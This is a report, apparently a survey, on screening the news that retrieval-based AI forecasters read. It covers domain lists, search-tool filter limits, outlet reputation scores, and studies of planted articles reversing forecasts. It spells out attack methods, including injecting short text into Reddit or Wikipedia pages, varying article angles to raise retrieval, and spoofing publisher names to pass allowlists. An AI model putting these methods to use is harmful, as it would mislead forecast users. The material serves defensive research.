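# Screening the evidence an AI forecaster retrieves: source lists, reputation scores, publication history, machine-text detection and duplicate detection

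## How planted articles reach an AI forecaster, and what a filter has to do

An AI forecasting system gives a probability or a predicted value in answer to a question about the future, such as whether a central bank will cut rates in June or how a share price will move over five days. A language model's training data doesn't cover the latest events, so the leading systems look up recent news before they answer. In these systems, called retrieval-based forecasters, a language model searches for articles, reads them and then outputs a forecast.

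ForecastBench compares AI forecasters with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind are now statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a July 2026 post by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark. The comparison involves some extrapolation because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

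Relying on news leaves a forecaster open to manipulation, because almost anyone can publish an article that it may retrieve. A planted article is one that someone publishes so that a forecaster will retrieve it and shift its forecast in a chosen direction. Screening means deciding, before the model forecasts, which retrieved articles it may read or how much weight they get.

### From question to probability

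*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequence of steps that later systems still broadly follow. Suppose the question is whether Tether, the company behind a widely used cryptocurrency, will be insolvent in 2025.

1. A language model breaks the question into sub-questions (Tether's reserves, its legal troubles) and turns them into search queries.
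2. A news search service returns articles for each query.
3. A cheap model rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6. In the 2024 system it saw only the title and the first 250 words. Low scorers drop out.
4. The model condenses each surviving article into a short summary, and the fifteen most relevant summaries go forward.
5. The forecasting model reads the question, the rules for settling it and the summaries, writes out reasons for yes and for no, and gives a probability. The system repeats this step, six times in the 2024 version.
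6. The system combines the separate forecasts into one number, here with a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the extremes.

Researchers usually measure a forecaster's accuracy with the Brier score, (p − o)², averaged over questions, where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25. The plain GPT-4 version of the system that Halawi and colleagues built scored 0.206 without news and 0.186 with it.

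Newer systems search more extensively than earlier ones. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several agents each write their own queries, read the results and search again. A supervisor model then looks for disagreements among the agents and runs further searches, and a statistical correction moves the final probability away from 0.5. On ForecastBench questions drawn from prediction markets, search improved the Brier score from 0.116 to 0.085. Operators are unlikely to give up that improvement, so turning off news search is a poor defence against planted articles.

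### Three places for a filter

A filter can act on the index (the stored collection being searched), on the search call or on the retrieved set. An operator who owns an index can choose which publishers to collect and record when each article arrived. An operator who rents a web search can do neither, but can add restrictions to the search call, such as a list of domains to exclude. Any operator can check the retrieved articles' domains, wording and similarity to one another before the model reads them. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, sorts defences into four stages, namely retrieval, reranking, generation and traceback. Screening covers roughly the first two, plus any removal of passages just before generation.

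Current AI forecasters filter the evidence they retrieve, but mostly for purposes other than catching planted articles. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report that Cassi's system filters articles for relevance and recency, and that xAI's system lets its Grok model search the web and the social network X, then averages eight forecasts. They mention no check on who published an article. The AIA Forecaster blocks the domains of the largest prediction markets to keep market prices out of the evidence. It also draws partly on an in-house collection of what Alur and colleagues call high-quality news, which is a form of source selection.

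Relevance rating cannot replace screening, because planted articles are written to be on topic. In experiments reported in *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026), the rating model gave planted articles an average score of 5.8 out of 6, compared with 3.4 for genuine ones.

### An attacker who can only publish

Much of the earlier research on poisoning retrieval systems assumed a well-placed attacker. Tran and colleagues describe methods that tune each passage against the retriever's internals, which requires access to the retriever. The attacker in the forecasting studies has far less access. This attacker knows the question and the direction in which to push the forecast, and can publish text where a crawler will collect it, but cannot see the model, the search system or its queries, and gets no feedback. The planted articles look like ordinary news reports but describe events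 that did not happen, and they contain no hidden instructions to the model.

Planting a false article is cheap, and people had motives to do it long before AI forecasters existed. In 2021 a fake press release on a paid newswire announced that Walmart would accept the cryptocurrency Litecoin. Litecoin's price rose about 30% before Walmart denied the claim. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) cites the case as evidence that anyone can use such channels.

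Attackers are only slightly hindered by not seeing an agent's search queries. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied AI agents that write reports from web searches and found that they repeatedly return to the same Reddit and Wikipedia pages on a given topic. Adding as few as 13 words to one such page could be enough for the agents to retrieve the attacker's text in 57% to 76% of runs.

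### What a planted article does to a forecast

Lu and Zhang tested this attacker on forecasters using 500 resolved yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench and an archive of 17.4 million news articles from 10,600 publishers. The forecasters ran on open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the planted articles, each 350 to 500 words long, with instructions never to mention the question, a market or a probability.

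The main measure is the reversal rate, which Lu and Zhang call the flip rate. It is the share of forecasts initially opposing the attacker's direction that moved to the attacker's side. One planted article per question reversed 56% of these forecasts, three reversed 70%, five 74% and ten 89%. On the Tether question, the forecaster gave a probability of 0.15 from the genuine news and 0.95 after five planted articles. Tether did not become insolvent, so the Brier score on that question rose from 0.02 to 0.90.

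Some of these forecasts would have moved without any deception. Because language models sample their answers, 12% of forecasts changed sides when Lu and Zhang ran the same forecaster twice on clean news. They also ran a placebo of five balanced articles per question, which moved 30% of eligible forecasts from below 0.5 to above it. Five slanted articles moved 74%, a net effect of 44 percentage points. They report no placebo with a single article, so the net effect of one slanted article is somewhere below the 56% measured.

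The forecaster behind those figures was also weak. Its Brier score with clean news was 0.250, no better than answering 0.5 every time and worse than the 0.159 it scored with no news. Only 15% of the questions resolved yes, so answering 0.15 every time would have scored 0.127. A model that raises its forecast when given any on-topic article is easy to push towards yes.

A second version, with instructions to respect base rates and a stricter relevance cutoff, had a Brier score of 0.184 on clean news. Five planted articles still reversed 77% of the forecasts the attacker opposed. The Brier score rose to 0.372 when the attacker always pushed against the forecast the system would otherwise have made. The stricter cutoff helped the attacker because it removed a larger share of the genuine articles than of the planted ones. Planted articles made up an average of 3.7 of the 5 documents this version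 kept, compared with 4.1 of 10 in the looser version.

The effect that Lu and Zhang found also appears in better models. Zhang and Stadie tested five frontier models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.20, on 183 questions about stocks and 308 resolved prediction-market questions about sports, politics and the economy. In one arm of the study, they placed an invented article at the top of the five passages that the model read. The article reversed 82% of the forecasts it contradicted on stocks and 74% on the market questions. The reversal rate was highest for politics, at 88%, and lowest for sports, at 51%.

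Zhang and Stadie use tighter controls. A plain re-run reversed 17% of opposed stock forecasts. On the market questions, 5% of opposed forecasts reversed when the planted article was in the archive but the search had not returned it. They also put a genuine article, new to the system, in the same top position. It changed 22% of stock decisions (up, down or no call), compared with 64% for the invented article. Fresh news of any kind therefore accounts for about a third of the effect, and the invented claim accounts for the rest.

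The experiment's design favours the attacker in two ways. The planted article always came first in the context, and on the stock questions the researchers used only articles that had already moved a separate screening model in the intended direction. The attack was less effective at the longer forecast horizon, where the reversal rate on stock questions from ForecastBench was 54% at thirty days, compared with 72% at seven days.

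### How often the search finds it

A planted article has no effect if the search never returns it. In Lu and Zhang's archive, the search returned 84% of planted articles. Zhang and Stadie found much lower rates for simple systems and much higher rates for elaborate ones. They rebuilt the AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system from their published descriptions, added one invented article to the archive, and let each system search as usual. The table gives the share of runs that retrieved the article, then the share of opposed forecasts that reversed.

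| System | Stocks | Sports | Politics | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, one forecast | 17% / 33% | 23% / 16% | 33% / 31% | 28% / 30% |
| AIA Forecaster (rebuilt) | 88% / 33% | 88% / 22% | 98% / 63% | 89% / 46% |
| Grok system (rebuilt) | 90% / 41% | 85% / 26% | 97% / 74% | 83% / 57% |

The gap arises because ten agents with differently worded queries find articles that one query misses. An attacker can get a similar effect by varying the planted articles. Against the single-search system, four articles that covered an invented event from the same angle did no better than one, with 25% of runs retrieving at least one of them. When the four articles covered the event as an earnings story, a sector story, a price story and an economic story, that share rose to 59%.

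Many clean stock forecasts are close to zero and change sign by chance, so most of the single search's 33% reversal rate for stocks is noise, while most of the AIA Forecaster's 33% comes from the article. The elaborate systems dilute the article because each agent reads about 22 passages, while the simple system reads five. How much this helps depends on the underlying model. With the article forced into its first search results, the rebuilt AIA Forecaster reversed 54% of opposed stock forecasts when it ran on three lighter models and 96% when it ran on Grok 4.20.

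The retrieval rate of about 90% may well be too high for the live systems. The rebuilt versions searched archives of only about 3,000 to 4,500 passages, where a planted article competes with few others, and they lacked the vendors' own search and ranking, including Bridgewater's in-house news collection. Stadie also co-wrote the AIA report, so the reconstruction at least comes from someone who knows the original. Lu and Zhang added the planted articles directly to their own copy of the news archive. The search still had to find them, but the study did not test whether a crawler would have collected them. Neither team published planted articles on the open web, for good reason, so the true rate there is unknown.

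An operator cannot rely on overall accuracy to reveal an attack. On Zhang and Stadie's stock questions, the forecaster got the direction right 52% of the time under attack, compared with 48% on clean news. Its accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the attacker had picked the wrong direction and rose from 46% to 86% when the attacker had picked the right one. These changes mostly cancel out in the average, so a filter has to examine the articles to catch the attack.

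### Whether the model weighs the source itself

Lu and Zhang tested whether their forecaster would trust a Reuters report over the same words on an unknown site, as a careful human reader would. They attributed identical planted articles to a major wire service, an obscure site, or one of the outlets most common in the archive. The average shifts towards the attacker's side were +0.215, +0.212 and +0.214 respectively, so the model did no source screening of its own in this test.

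The result is limited because the models were small and the label may not have reached the forecasting model, which reads bullet-point summaries. The prompts that Lu and Zhang print have no separate field for the publisher. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found clear source preferences in 13 open models, including Qwen2.5-7B, the model behind two of Lu and Zhang's three forecasters. When two labelled sources contradicted each other, the models favoured government bodies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. But repeating the less credible claim reversed this preference, and someone who can publish at will can easily repeat a claim.

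Newer models differ widely in how much a source's track record affects their choices. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources with unequal track records, then swapped the records. GPT-6 Sol changed its choice every time. Qwen3.8-27B could name the more reliable source in 99.5% of cases, yet the swap moved its choices by 0 points. An operator would therefore have to test the particular model in use. Even a favourable result would only show that the model uses track records stated in the prompt, and a news search does not supply them.

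Models can also rely on flawed evidence even when they are able to detect the flaw. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on statistics that could not be true, such as a margin of error far too small for the sample. When asked to review the claim alone, the models usually caught the flaw, though they mostly missed it in one of the three subject areas. When asked to combine the claim with three other sources, they gave impossible figures about 74% of the extra influence they gave valid ones. Telling the models to verify the numbers lowered their trust in valid statistics as well as impossible ones.

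Zhang and Stadie found much the same in forecasting. Their prompt showed the source of every passage and told the model to weigh the evidence critically, but the model questioned the invented event in its written reasoning in only 4% to 6% of forecasts. The supervisor in the rebuilt AIA Forecaster noted thin sourcing in 29% of attacked runs, but it can replace the agents' average only when its confidence is high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. A filter outside the model therefore has to screen out planted articles.

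### Measuring a filter

A filter's false-positive rate is the share of genuine articles it removes, and its miss rate is the share of planted articles it lets through. Most filters give each article a suspicion score and remove articles whose score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold reduces the miss rate but raises the false-positive rate.

Researchers use the AUROC to compare filters without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a filter scores a random planted article as more suspicious than a random genuine one. A filter that guesses at random gets 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly gets 1. A filter with a high AUROC can still miss many planted articles when its threshold is set to reject very few genuine ones.

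The chance that a flagged article is actually planted depends on how common planted articles are, as well as on the filter's two error rates. Suppose 1 in 500 retrieved articles is planted, and a filter catches 95% of planted articles but also flags 5% of genuine ones. Among 50,000 retrieved articles, 100 are planted and 49,900 are genuine. The filter flags 95 of the planted articles and 2,495 of the genuine ones, so about 4% of the 2,590 flagged articles are planted.

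The AIA report contains a real example of the same arithmetic. Alur and colleagues used a language model to flag search results that leaked information from after the forecast date, and checked 502 of its verdicts by hand. The model had flagged 81 of these results, of which 16 (about 20%) were actual leaks. It had also missed 9 of the 25 actual leaks, or 36%. Alur and colleagues instead divide the 9 misses by all 502 verdicts and report a low false-negative rate of 1.8%, a calculation that can make a mediocre detector look excellent when leaks are rare.

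The figure of 1 in 500 is an average, and planted articles cluster on the questions whose forecasts someone wants to change. In Lu and Zhang's study, about four of every ten documents that reached the forecaster on an attacked question were planted. At that rate, about 93% of the example filter's alarms would be correct. On questions that nobody attacked, every alarm is false. If the forecaster reads ten genuine articles per question and the errors are independent, a filter with a 5% false-positive rate would remove at least one genuine article on 40% of these questions.

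The chance of a miss similarly grows with the number of articles. When a single article can reverse the forecast, an attacker who publishes five needs only one to get through. If the filter misses each article 5% of the time, again assuming independence, at least one gets through 23% of the time. The miss rate can also rise as the attacker adapts. Both studies tested some filters that stopped the original articles but let many through once the attacker had adapted to them.

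## Lists of permitted and blocked domains

The simplest filter checks only which website an article came from, using a list of domains, such as reuters.com, written by the operator. An allowlist admits only articles from the listed domains, while a blocklist admits all articles except those. A blocklist does little against new sites, because the operator has to know of a site before blocking it and an attacker can register another domain for a few dollars. It is more useful against large platforms where anyone can post.

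### Matching an address to the list

A web address such as https://www.reuters.com/markets/rates has a scheme (https), a host name (www.reuters.com) and a path (/markets/rates). The filter extracts the host name, converts it to lower case and compares it with each entry on the list. The two match if the host name is identical to the entry or ends with a dot followed by the entry. The entry reuters.com therefore also covers www.reuters.com and every other subdomain, which only the owner of reuters.com can create.

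Small errors in this comparison can make the list ineffective. Without the dot, the entry reuters.com would also match notreuters.com, which anyone could own. Comparing only the start of the host name is also unsafe, because the owner of example.net can create reuters.com.example.net. Vulners' *Claude Code has a Domain Validation Bypass* describes an error of this kind in Anthropic's coding agent. The agent's web-fetching tool tested whether an address started with a trusted domain such as docs.python.org, so an attacker could have registered a look-alike domain that passed.

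A permitted address can also redirect to a different site, so the filter has to check the final address as well as the first. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) check both addresses in FABench, a test environment for forecasting agents.

Hosting platforms need separate treatment because their customers write what appears on the subdomains. Each Substack newsletter has its own subdomain, so permitting substack.com admits them all. An operator who trusts one newsletter should list only that subdomain.

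### Where the operator applies the list

One way to apply a list is to send it with the search call, so that the provider filters the results. The main search tools for language models all support this in some form. OpenAI accepts up to 100 permitted or 100 blocked domains, while xAI's *Web Search* gives a limit of five. Anthropic's *Web search tool* states no maximum for either kind of list, but warns that a very long one can make the search fail. Google documents only a blocklist for Grounding with Google Search, its service for developers who use Gemini models. A second Google tool, for building agents, accepts both kinds of list.

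| Search tool | Permitted domains | Blocked domains |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI web search | up to 100 | up to 100 |
| Anthropic web search | no number stated | no number stated |
| xAI web search | up to 5 | up to 5 |
| Grounding with Google Search | none documented | no number stated |
| Google Search tool for agents | up to 20 | up to 2,000 |

These tools limit the filters an operator can set. Anthropic and xAI accept either a permitted list or a blocked list in a request, but not both, so an operator cannot permit a newspaper and block its sponsored articles in the same request. Anthropic's search tool accepts paths, so the operator can permit selected sections of the site instead. But according to Anthropic's *Server tools*, the tool that opens a page at a given address matches only the domain, so an entry with a path never matches. A block on example.com/sponsored would keep those pages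 out of the search results but would not stop the agent from opening one directly.

The second option is to apply the list after retrieval, in the operator's own code. The list can then be any length and can combine permitted and blocked entries. Length matters because the only allowlist that researchers have tested against planted articles in a forecaster had 2,000 publishers. Applying that list through OpenAI's search tool would take 20 calls per query, and applying it through xAI's would take 400.

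Dropping articles after retrieval leaves gaps in the results. FABench divides each search between a stored archive and the live web, and doesn't replace the web pages that its checks remove. In a sample of 700 forecasts, the archive filled 91% of its places in the results, but the web filled only 66%. The checks mostly remove pages with information from after the forecast date, but a domain list would leave similar gaps. An operator can compensate by requesting more results than the model needs.

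This option also requires a search service that returns its results to the operator before the model reads them. The hosted tools from OpenAI and Anthropic run the search on the provider's servers, and the operator sees the addresses only in the finished response. The operator can then reject the forecast and run it again, but it is too late to keep an article from the model.

Checking the addresses afterwards is still worthwhile. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a user reported that blocked domains appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 test cases, and that the number varied between 5 and 65 in other runs. Another participant couldn't reproduce the problem, and the user didn't see it again in two or three later runs. The report is anecdotal, but the check is easy because OpenAI returns the full list of addresses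 the model consulted. That list also contains data feeds labelled with names like oai-finance instead of domains, so a strict check needs a rule for them.

The third option is to write the list into the prompt and tell the model to rely only on the listed sites. The model still reads unlisted articles, so this works only if it discounts them. That is a weak safeguard, since the model in Zhang and Stadie's tests rarely questioned the invented event even when told to weigh the evidence critically.

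### The lists that forecasters already use

Published forecasting systems use domain lists mainly to hide answers from the model during tests on past questions. FABench blocks 14 prediction-market domains, and the AIA Forecaster also blocks prediction markets. The agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) can open any address it finds in a question, except those on a blacklist of sites that might contain the outcome, such as polymarket.com. The blacklist is necessary because a date filter on the search has no effect when the agent opens a page directly.

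When the second system refuses a request, it returns an empty page with an error message, so that the agent can learn not to try again. FABench returns the same error whether a page is blocked, withheld or unavailable, so the agent cannot learn from the error what is on the list.

Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on prediction-market questions, comes closer to an allowlist. According to Alur and colleagues, it limits models to a fixed set of news sources. They object that this makes forecasting considerably easier, because they consider effective search arguably the most important part of the task. The restriction would also keep out articles from unknown sites, though they don't describe that as its purpose.

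### An allowlist against planted articles

Lu and Zhang tested an allowlist on the weaker of their two Qwen forecasters. The list kept the 2,000 publishers with the most articles, out of roughly 10,600 in their archive. Each question had five planted articles that all pushed the forecast towards yes. These articles carried the names of obscure publishers in one condition and the names of publishers on the list in another.

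| Condition | Average shift towards yes | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| No list | +0.215 | 74% |
| Allowlist, obscure publishers | −0.004 | 14% |
| Allowlist, false names of listed publishers | +0.213 | 77% |

The 14% in the middle row is about what the forecaster produces when it runs twice on clean news. The list did not appear to make forecasts on clean news less accurate, since the Brier score was 0.250 without it and 0.248 with it.

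The attack results follow almost directly from the set-up. The list removes every planted article when their publishers are all unlisted, leaving the forecaster with only genuine news, and removes none when their publishers are all listed. In the second case, this model ignores publisher names anyway. The test confirms that the filter works as designed and that a false entry in the publisher field defeats it.

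The clean Brier score is a weak test of how much the allowlist reduces accuracy, because this forecaster was more accurate with no news at all, so discarding articles could hardly make it worse. Lu and Zhang don't report allowlist results for their stricter forecaster, which made better use of the articles it read.

FABench offers better evidence on how much accuracy AI forecasters lose without the open web, although its archive is a broad crawl and not a vetted list. Wang and colleagues gave eight recent models the same 287 questions under four conditions: no search, a fixed archive, the live web, and the archive and live web together. The archive held 20.1 million captures of news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles. For every model, the conditions with web search beat the archive alone by at most 1.5 points on the Brier Index, defined as 100(1 − √B), where B is the Brier score. The leading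 models scored 57 to 58, where 1.5 points correspond to a difference of about 0.013 in the Brier score.

That is a modest loss, and a forecaster might reasonably accept it in return for control over its sources. The result holds for questions about widely followed events, such as central-bank decisions and large companies' earnings. The loss from using a fixed collection is likely to be larger where only a small local outlet covers the story.

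Lu and Zhang's method of choosing their 2,000 publishers is also questionable, because they ranked publishers by volume, which doesn't measure reliability. The archive held 17.4 million articles over 16 months, so the publisher in 2,000th place contributed at most 8,700 of them (17.4 million divided by 2,000), or about 18 a day. A site that publishes machine-written text could easily reach that number. An operator who builds a list this way should therefore count only articles from before the list was announced, or have a person review the entries.

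### Publisher labels, verified domains and signatures

Whether a real attacker could reproduce the condition with false names depends on where the publisher field comes from. Lu and Zhang typed in the names themselves. An attacker can't make reuters.com serve an article without breaking into the site, but they control everything on their own page that identifies its source, including the byline, the site name in the metadata and the "Reuters" at the top of the story. If a news database copies its publisher field from any of these, the false name will get the article past the list.

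An allowlist based on the address the crawler fetched is much harder to fool than one based on the publisher's name. The crawler records that address itself, and when it connects over HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's standard protocol, the site must also present a certificate showing that it controls the domain. Lu and Zhang call the publisher field in a crawled collection attacker-controlled metadata, which is too broad for a collection that keeps the fetched address.

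This assurance applies only to the party that made the connection. An operator who buys articles from an aggregator or a news database has to trust the supplier to identify the publisher of each one correctly. Digital signatures could remove this reliance on the supplier. The publisher would sign each article with a private key, and anyone could use the matching public key to confirm that the publisher issued exactly that text. A signed feed does this for a stream of articles. Content credentials, a standard developed mainly for images and video, attach a signed record of who issued a file and how it was edited. Applied to news text, either method would let an operator verify an article that had passed through several intermediaries.

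Lu and Zhang recommend signed feeds or verified domains, but they tested neither. Most news text today is unsigned, so a forecaster that accepted only signed text would discard nearly everything it retrieves. A signature also identifies the issuer without showing that the story is true. A press-release wire, for example, could sign a false release as easily as a genuine one.

### Planted text on a permitted domain

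An attacker who knows that an allowlist is in use will try to get content onto a listed site or imitate one. The easiest way is to use a look-alike domain. In the Doppelganger campaign, which the research group EU DisinfoLab exposed in 2022, Russian operators copied the websites of Der Spiegel, The Guardian and other outlets onto domains with similar names. A correctly matched allowlist blocks such sites, because a domain that differs by one letter is a different domain. They can still get through if the forecaster's operator uses a blocklist, lets a model judge which sites to trust, or adds a look-alike to the allowlist by mistake.

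Press-release wires are a harder case, because they are paid to publish other people's announcements. Zhang and Stadie note that the indices behind commercial search services contain these wires alongside the major publishers. The false Walmart release of 2021 appeared on GlobeNewswire, an established wire, which later said that someone had used a fraudulent account. Reuters and other news organisations briefly repeated the announcement. An allowlist that included either GlobeNewswire or Reuters would have admitted the story from a genuine web address.

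Blocking the wires would remove much real evidence, especially for questions about share prices, since companies use them to announce earnings and takeovers. It would also miss some releases, because finance portals and newspapers republish them under their own domains. An operator can instead hold each release until the announcement also appears on the company's own website. That rule would probably have stopped the Walmart release, but it would delay genuine ones slightly.

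Attackers and insiders can also change pages on reputable sites. The Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington, publishes a map of the front line in Ukraine, and Polymarket has used the map to settle bets on whether Russia would capture particular towns. In November 2025 an edit showed a Russian advance in Myrnohrad just as a market on the town was due to settle. The institute removed the edit within a day and called it unauthorised.

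Any sensible allowlist for that question would have included the institute, since its map determined the outcome. A forecaster that read the map during those hours would have found false evidence on the most authoritative page available. If the market settles on the altered map, a forecaster that follows the alteration scores well, so it is unclear whether its forecast should count as wrong.

### Pages that anyone can edit

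Adding a comment to a Reddit thread is easier than breaking into a think tank's website. User-generated content means pages that anyone can add text to, such as forum threads and wikis. The Cornell Tech study *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* measured how much of this content three open research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, retrieve. The agents answered 176 questions in 11 groups, on subjects such as cancelling a subscription, antivirus software and investing in cryptocurrency. They searched Google and ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old.

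The study counted eight platforms as user-generated: Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora. They supplied between 17% and 23% of the addresses the agents retrieved. In at least 10 of the 11 groups, each agent retrieved the same user-generated page for two or more questions, so an attacker could find a promising page by running similar searches in advance.

To test an attack without changing real web pages, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov placed a program between each agent and its search service. For each group of questions, they chose the user-generated page that the agent retrieved most often. Whenever a search returned that page, the program added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service to the short excerpt the agent received.

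| Agent | User-generated share of retrieved addresses | Runs that retrieved the planted text | Reports that named the invented entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 17% | 61% | 31% |
| STORM | 19% | 76% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 23% | 57% | 22% |

Among the runs that retrieved the planted text, 38% to 51% of the reports named the invented entity. With three altered pages per group, this rose to 42% to 62%. The short excerpts favour the attacker, since 13 words make up about a third of what the agent sees of the page. In a second test, the agents received whole Reddit threads from three target pages, with about 130 planted words at the end. The planted text was at most 4% of everything retrieved, but 18% to 31% of all reports named the entity.

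The effect depended heavily on the subject. On cryptocurrency investment, the subject closest to financial forecasting, the agents named the invented currency in 0% to 30% of the runs that had retrieved it. These figures are rough because each group had only about 16 questions. The study measured whether a report mentions a product, and getting a mention may be easier than changing a forecaster's probability. The study does show that a list of well-known domains provides no protection if it includes Reddit.

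Commercial agents differ in how often they cite user-generated pages. On the same 176 questions, these pages made up 12% of Gemini Deep Research's citations, but only 3 of OpenAI Deep Research's 748. Citations show only part of what an agent reads, and the researchers couldn't test the attack on either system without publishing planted text on the live web.

Blocking the eight platforms removes this route, with little measured harm to the reports. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov ran Co-STORM on all 176 questions with and without a blocklist. With the blocklist, the average number of retrieved addresses fell from 12.5 to 10.2 per question because the agent didn't search for replacements. Citations fell from 14.9 to 12.9 per report. A language model graded the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. A measure of source diversity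 fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

The researchers nevertheless write in their abstract that blocking degrades the reports. A loss of 0.04 points hardly supports that, though they reasonably argue that the grades mostly reflect how well the underlying model writes and could miss the loss of first-hand experience from forums. The relevant test for forecasting would compare Brier scores with and without these pages, but the study contains no forecasts. Reddit may help much more with a question about a video game's release date than with one about interest rates.

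A short blocklist is enough to remove most of this material. Reddit, YouTube and Facebook supplied more than 90% of the user-generated addresses for each of the three agents, so even the five domains that xAI's search tool can block would cover most of it. Smaller forums and the comment sections of news sites would still get through. So would posts on X if the forecaster searches X with a separate tool, as xAI's forecasting system does. All posts on X share one domain, so a domain list can only admit or exclude the whole network.

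Wikipedia is the hardest of the eight to give up, because forecasters use it for background and some questions are resolved using its contents. FABench keeps it but replaces each page with the last revision before the forecast date. This prevents later information from leaking into a test, but it does not protect against an edit made the evening before that date.

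## Reputation scores for news outlets

A reputation score grades how reliable a news outlet is in general. A domain list can only admit or reject a site, but scores also let an operator give less reliable outlets less weight. Operators can buy scores from human raters, estimate them from data or ask a language model for them.

### Scores from human raters

NewsGuard, an American company, employs journalists who rate news sites from 0 to 100. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine criteria, and a site gets either all or none of the points for each.

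| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Publishes no significant amount of false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Names the people in charge | 5 |
| Names its writers, with contact details or biographies | 5 |

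A NewsGuard analyst drafts the rating, asks the site to comment on any criterion it may fail, and passes the draft to senior editors. NewsGuard rates sites with 75 points or more as generally credible and those below 60 as unreliable. It doesn't score satire sites or platforms that mainly host unvetted posts.

Under these weights, a site that failed the two heaviest criteria and passed the other seven would score 60, so a filter that rejects scores below 60 would admit it. In practice, such a site would probably also fail the criteria on corrections or headlines. Honest outlets can also lose points for reasons unrelated to accuracy. NewsGuard acknowledges that highly professional sites in dangerous places get 95 instead of 100 because they withhold their reporters' names.

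Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), another American rating service, reads at least ten headlines and five full stories from each outlet. According to its *Methodology*, the factual score is 0.40F + 0.25S + 0.25T + 0.10B, where F reflects failed fact checks from the past five years, S poor sourcing, T lack of transparency and B one-sidedness, each on a scale from 0 (best) to 10. An outlet with F = 4, S = 6, T = 7 and B = 6 would score 5.45, which MBFC calls "mixed".

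MBFC then sorts outlets into three credibility tiers using a separate points system. An outlet gets up to 4 points for factual reporting, 3 for political balance, 2 for traffic and 1 for having operated for ten years. It loses 1 or 2 points if it comes from a country with little press freedom. A score of 6 or more means high credibility, 3 to 5 medium and 0 to 2 low. Reuters gets the full 10 and the Bangkok Post gets 5.

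The factual score is more useful than the tier for screening planted articles, because the tier also depends on politics and size. Among small, young outlets that MBFC rates "high" for factual reporting, a centrist one gets 3 + 3 = 6 points, which puts it in the high tier, while a strongly partisan one gets 3 + 1 = 4, which puts it in the medium tier. However, a new site that no fact-checker has examined can get a perfect mark on the most heavily weighted component of the factual score.

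NewsGuard says it covers more than 35,000 online sources, including podcasts and television, from publishers that account for over 95% of online engagement with news. Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data* reported 9,850 active outlets in July 2026.

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings, found that they generally correlated highly, and combined them into one set covering 11,520 domains. This agreement suggests that raters apply similar standards, but it doesn't show how much more often an article from a high-scoring outlet is true than one from a low-scoring outlet, which a forecaster's operator would want to know. MBFC says that its ratings are human assessments and that no accepted scientific standard for measuring media bias exists.

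### The charge of political bias

Conservative critics have long accused both services of marking down right-leaning outlets. In *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, Sibarium (2026) objects that NewsGuard scores China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, more than twice as high as the conservative American channel Newsmax. He adds that NewsGuard has offered its ratings to AI companies since 2023.

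The dispute has also reached the courts. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) covers NewsGuard's lawsuit against the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that appeals judges have questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm the company suffered from the commission's investigation and from a merger settlement in the advertising industry.

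NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical because there is no liberal or conservative way to publish corrections. This argument is reasonable for the corrections criterion but weaker for the two most heavily weighted criteria, where an analyst has to decide which claims are egregiously misleading and which omissions matter.

MBFC's low tier contains 527 left-leaning outlets and 1,231 right-leaning ones. MBFC attributes the gap mainly to which sites it reviews, because users submit more right-leaning sites and it has documented over 1,000 sites from politically connected networks that imitate local newspapers. The low-tier counts equal about 16% of the number of outlets MBFC places clearly on the left and 30% of the number it places clearly on the right. These shares are approximate because the low-tier counts include some outlets near the centre. More submissions would explain the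 higher count on the right but not the higher rate. The imitation newspapers could account for part of the difference in rates, so the figures don't show whether the raters are biased.

Politically slanted reputation scores could bias the evidence a forecaster retrieves on elections and legislation, but they would matter little for a question about interest rates. An operator can check for this bias by running political questions with and without the scores and seeing whether the forecasts shift towards one party.

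### Estimating reputation from links

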